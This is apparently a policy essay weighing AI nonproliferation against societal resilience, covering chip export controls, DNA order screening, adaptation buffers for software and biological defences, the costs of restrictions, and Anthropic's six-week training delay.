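Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI. She excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control because societies have long experience adapting to new weapons but have never lived with machines more capable than people. She also thinks export controls could reasonably limit who can build the enormous clusters needed for the best models, but that they can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement.

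This exemption helps for a shorter time than it might seem. The first model capable of escaping control will probably need an enormous cluster, but the cost of reaching that capability will fall, as with any other fixed capability. Barnett (2026) worries in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the power to stop dangerous training runs if better methods let developers do them on small, unmonitored clusters. If Toner is right that people can't simply adapt to this danger, a government would have to use the years of restriction to find out how to build such systems safely.

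### The case for chip security, secrecy and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defends a version of the policy Toner criticises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the major powers to keep AI that could help build weapons away from terrorists and small hostile states. Their proposals cover chips, secret information and the models the public uses.

Anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence that named the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and officials would check the disposal of old chips so that nobody could secretly resell them. Chips might also need renewed electronic permission periodically, or connect only to others on an approved list. The system would resemble the NRC's tracking of the two most dangerous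 categories of radioactive source and be far stricter than current US chip controls.

Developers would also have to protect their weights and research from terrorists and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect developers to keep out the most capable governments, which they think would take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers. But they want countries to agree not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

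For models in public use, they propose safeguards, identity checks for people who need hazardous information, and compulsory government tests. They would rather not license developers, because good practice changes every year and most agencies couldn't keep up. Instead, the law would presume developers partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm. This avoids locking in rules that soon go out of date, but a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer is worth.

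To show that chips are worth controlling, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that more compute makes models better, but much weaker evidence that limiting chips will keep a particular ability out of reach, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling.

The April 2025 version of this strategy calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and says it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, though Toner describes the strategy as an attempt to prevent proliferation indefinitely. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which she wouldn't oppose. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much intrusion to accept for a delay, and how much effort to put into defence instead.

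### The case for resilience

Resilience means being able to withstand an attack and recover from it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of computer security. The internet made new attacks possible, including self-spreading worms that did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and learning to distribute fixes faster, and governments did not restrict computers. Tools that could find flaws on a superhuman scale were free for anyone to download, and defenders came to rely on them.

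Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. This limits what the precedent can prove, because a society can't safely learn about engineered pandemics the way companies learned about attacks, by surviving them.

The two are wary of "extraordinary" interventions, and use three criteria to judge how extraordinary a proposal is:

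- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, without evidence that the harm has occurred, and especially when less restrictive remedies exist.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the developer of a tool that somebody else might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

A proposal that meets more of these criteria needs a stronger justification. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic seems to meet all three. A law passed by Congress that let officials block dangerous models would meet the first two. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls a modest intervention because countries often restrict sensitive exports, but they don't expect the controls to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

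They also explain why governments neglect resilience. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local authorities to spend money and cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Restriction also puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, which people find satisfying.

Resilience and restriction are less opposed than this debate can suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of synthetic DNA orders, as does Toner, and such screening is a supply-side control on a physical product. Some of the best resilience measures may be controls of this kind.

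### When a temporary restriction helps

The strongest reply to Toner, and to Kapoor and Narayanan, is that the natural lag may be too short for the defences they recommend. If a capability will spread in six months and the defence takes eighteen, society is exposed for a year:

unprotected time = time to build the defence − time until the capability spreads

Suppose a dangerous capability would spread a year before the defence against it is ready. A restriction that delays the spread by six months halves that period of exposure, and one that delays it by a year removes it. If the defence takes only four months and would be ready before the capability spreads anyway, extra delay adds no protection. If nobody builds the defence, the restriction only postpones the danger.

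A restriction that only delays access to a dangerous technology still makes people safer while it lasts. That benefit ends when the restriction fails, but defences built in the meantime remain useful.

Delay is worth most when defenders can use it, and all the parties to this debate could accept a test based on that idea. Toner's adaptation buffer depends on it, and Hendrycks and colleagues want time to strengthen infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that voluntary testing before release could help by giving defenders longer to prepare. Pilz and colleagues say that protection against the spread of harmful capabilities depends on how long malicious people take to get one after a large developer discovers it.

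#### Software flaws

A software flaw is harmless once its developer has written a fix and every user has installed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally gives developers 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it before publishing the details. That is about four months, while open models lag closed ones at hacking by six to seven. If defenders got access to a new closed model on its first day and started at once, they would have two or three months to spare.

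Staged access is one way to give defenders a head start. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could prepare before similar models spread. The delay was useful in that respect, at least for companies that had early access and could fix their products quickly.

Many organisations can't install updates quickly. A hospital that takes a year to install an update is exposed for about six months, and a further six months' delay would protect it. A factory controller that nobody can update may stay in use for another decade, so a six-month delay would make little difference. Its owner would do better to disconnect it from the internet.

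Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was, as GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. If defenders use closed models to find and fix thousands of flaws, an attacker with a weaker model can use the published fixes to attack machines that haven't been updated. Restricting the best models doesn't solve this, so software companies need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on people's machines.

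#### Biological defences

Defences against disease usually take longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about 11 months later. This was exceptionally fast, and most people still waited months more for a dose.

An adaptation buffer gives governments time to prepare to make vaccines quickly, although they can't make a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has designed yet. Governments have backed a goal of developing vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Meeting it would save nearly eight months in every later pandemic, compared with 2020. But factories, trial networks and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs take years to build or develop, and open models trail closed ones by only about four months in general ability.

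Screening DNA orders is quicker to arrange, but even the November 2026 policy needs 11 months to take full effect.

| Defence | Time needed | Time until the capability spreads | Unprotected time | With six months' extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing well-maintained software | About 4 months | 6 months | None | None |
| Updating a slow hospital's systems | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | None |
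| Starting DNA screening under the new policy | 11 months | 4 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| Replacing equipment that can't be updated | 10 years | 6 months | 9½ years | 9 years |

The lag given for DNA screening is the general lag, and the lag for biology specifically could be different. The hospital and the old equipment are illustrations. All the figures assume that defenders start as soon as the capability appears.

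They often start later than that. Toner quotes OpenAI's warning, from early 2025, that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, and concludes that the buffer for that capability had already begun. The US government didn't make good use of it. When the new screening policy takes full effect, more than two and a half years will have passed since the warning, and private buyers will still be able to use suppliers that don't screen.

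The case for a temporary restriction is nevertheless stronger in biology. Defences take longer to put in place than the lag lasts, and Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers even when defenders have better models. A restriction would also burden few legitimate users. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. That is a good reason to control these as well, but AI may reduce how much skill an attacker needs.

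A government that restricts a technology to gain time could tie the restriction to a specific defence. For example, it could ask developers not to publish the weights of expert-level virology models until every DNA supplier in the main producing countries screens its orders. Officials would then have a reason to finish the defence, and the public could see whether they were using the delay to do so.

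### What restriction costs

Restricting a model deprives honest users of its benefits. Suppose a model would be worth $10 billion a year to them and a restriction keeps it from everyone for six months. They lose up to $5 billion. If the danger is an attack that would do $500 billion of damage, the restriction has to lower the chance of that attack by one percentage point to break even. This is plausible if defenders use the six months to close off the route of attack, but otherwise the attacker may just wait for the restriction to end.

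Staged access reduces this loss because some people can use the model in the meantime, but it gives power to whoever chooses those people. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere developer in that position benefits from rules that keep competitors from overtaking it.

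The alternative is to let the government decide. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concedes that "there are many huge problems with" a government power to block models, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Since nobody can yet measure the models' risks well, officials will have to make contested judgements, and a government could use that uncertainty to punish a company it dislikes. This is another reason to require published criteria and court appeals, which the June directive lacked.

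The surveillance needed to enforce a restriction also grows as costs fall. Training the example model from the chips section in a month takes about 2,900 of Nvidia's H200 chips today. In three years, it will take about 130 chips if the compute needed halves every eight months, or three chips if the compute needed falls tenfold a year. A government that wanted to prevent such training could at first monitor only large data centres, but would eventually have to monitor ordinary offices too.

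Barnett suggests that officials would have to keep lowering the compute threshold, and might ask internet providers to look for signs that people were splitting a training run between several sites. They would probably also have to restrict research into more efficient training, because that research makes the threshold useless. To enforce that restriction, a government could keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

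Restricting research is tempting because slower progress could lengthen the delay. Under the formula, if costs halved every 12 months instead of every eight, the wait in the example would grow from 53 months to 80. To add as much time through higher costs alone, a government would have to make evasion ten times as expensive. But publishing an idea is much closer to protected speech than selling a chip is, and the encryption cases suggest that courts might resist such restrictions.

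Barnett concludes that governments should act early, while most AI computing is still in a few large data centres and monitoring it would cost relatively little. Kapoor and Narayanan draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. If the controls will need constant expansion, they want supporters to say in advance where that expansion would stop, and whether they would accept limits on open models or on where researchers may travel. They also expect other powerful digital technologies to follow AI, so powers a government acquires for this emergency could become permanent.

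Both arguments are reasonable, and they apply to different dangers. Barnett is worried about AI that could cause human extinction, a danger that might justify intrusive controls if nothing else would work. The same controls are much harder to justify for hacking, because software companies can fix many of the flaws that hackers exploit.

### What one developer's delay achieves

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he announced this in the sequel to a September essay calling for slower AI development. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful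 AI first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run. Lifland, a member of the group, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than a tenth of the delay itself, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay.

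A smaller delay can achieve more if developers repeat it. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that continuing this throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five, on the generous assumption that the requirement began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. All these forecasts are very uncertain.

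Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, since six weeks can erase much of one company's lead and still make little difference to when the world gets a dangerous capability.

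The delay could also be worthwhile for what Amodei says was its main purpose, improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If better security prevents a theft, it could keep the model out of other people's hands for far longer than three days.

It also matters to defenders whether a developer delays training or release. If a leading company postpones training and its competitors don't, the company gets the capability later, but the capability may spread just as soon, which shortens the adaptation buffer. If the company instead trains the model on schedule and gives it to defenders six weeks before everyone else, defenders have a six-week head start, unless a competitor releases an equivalent model sooner.
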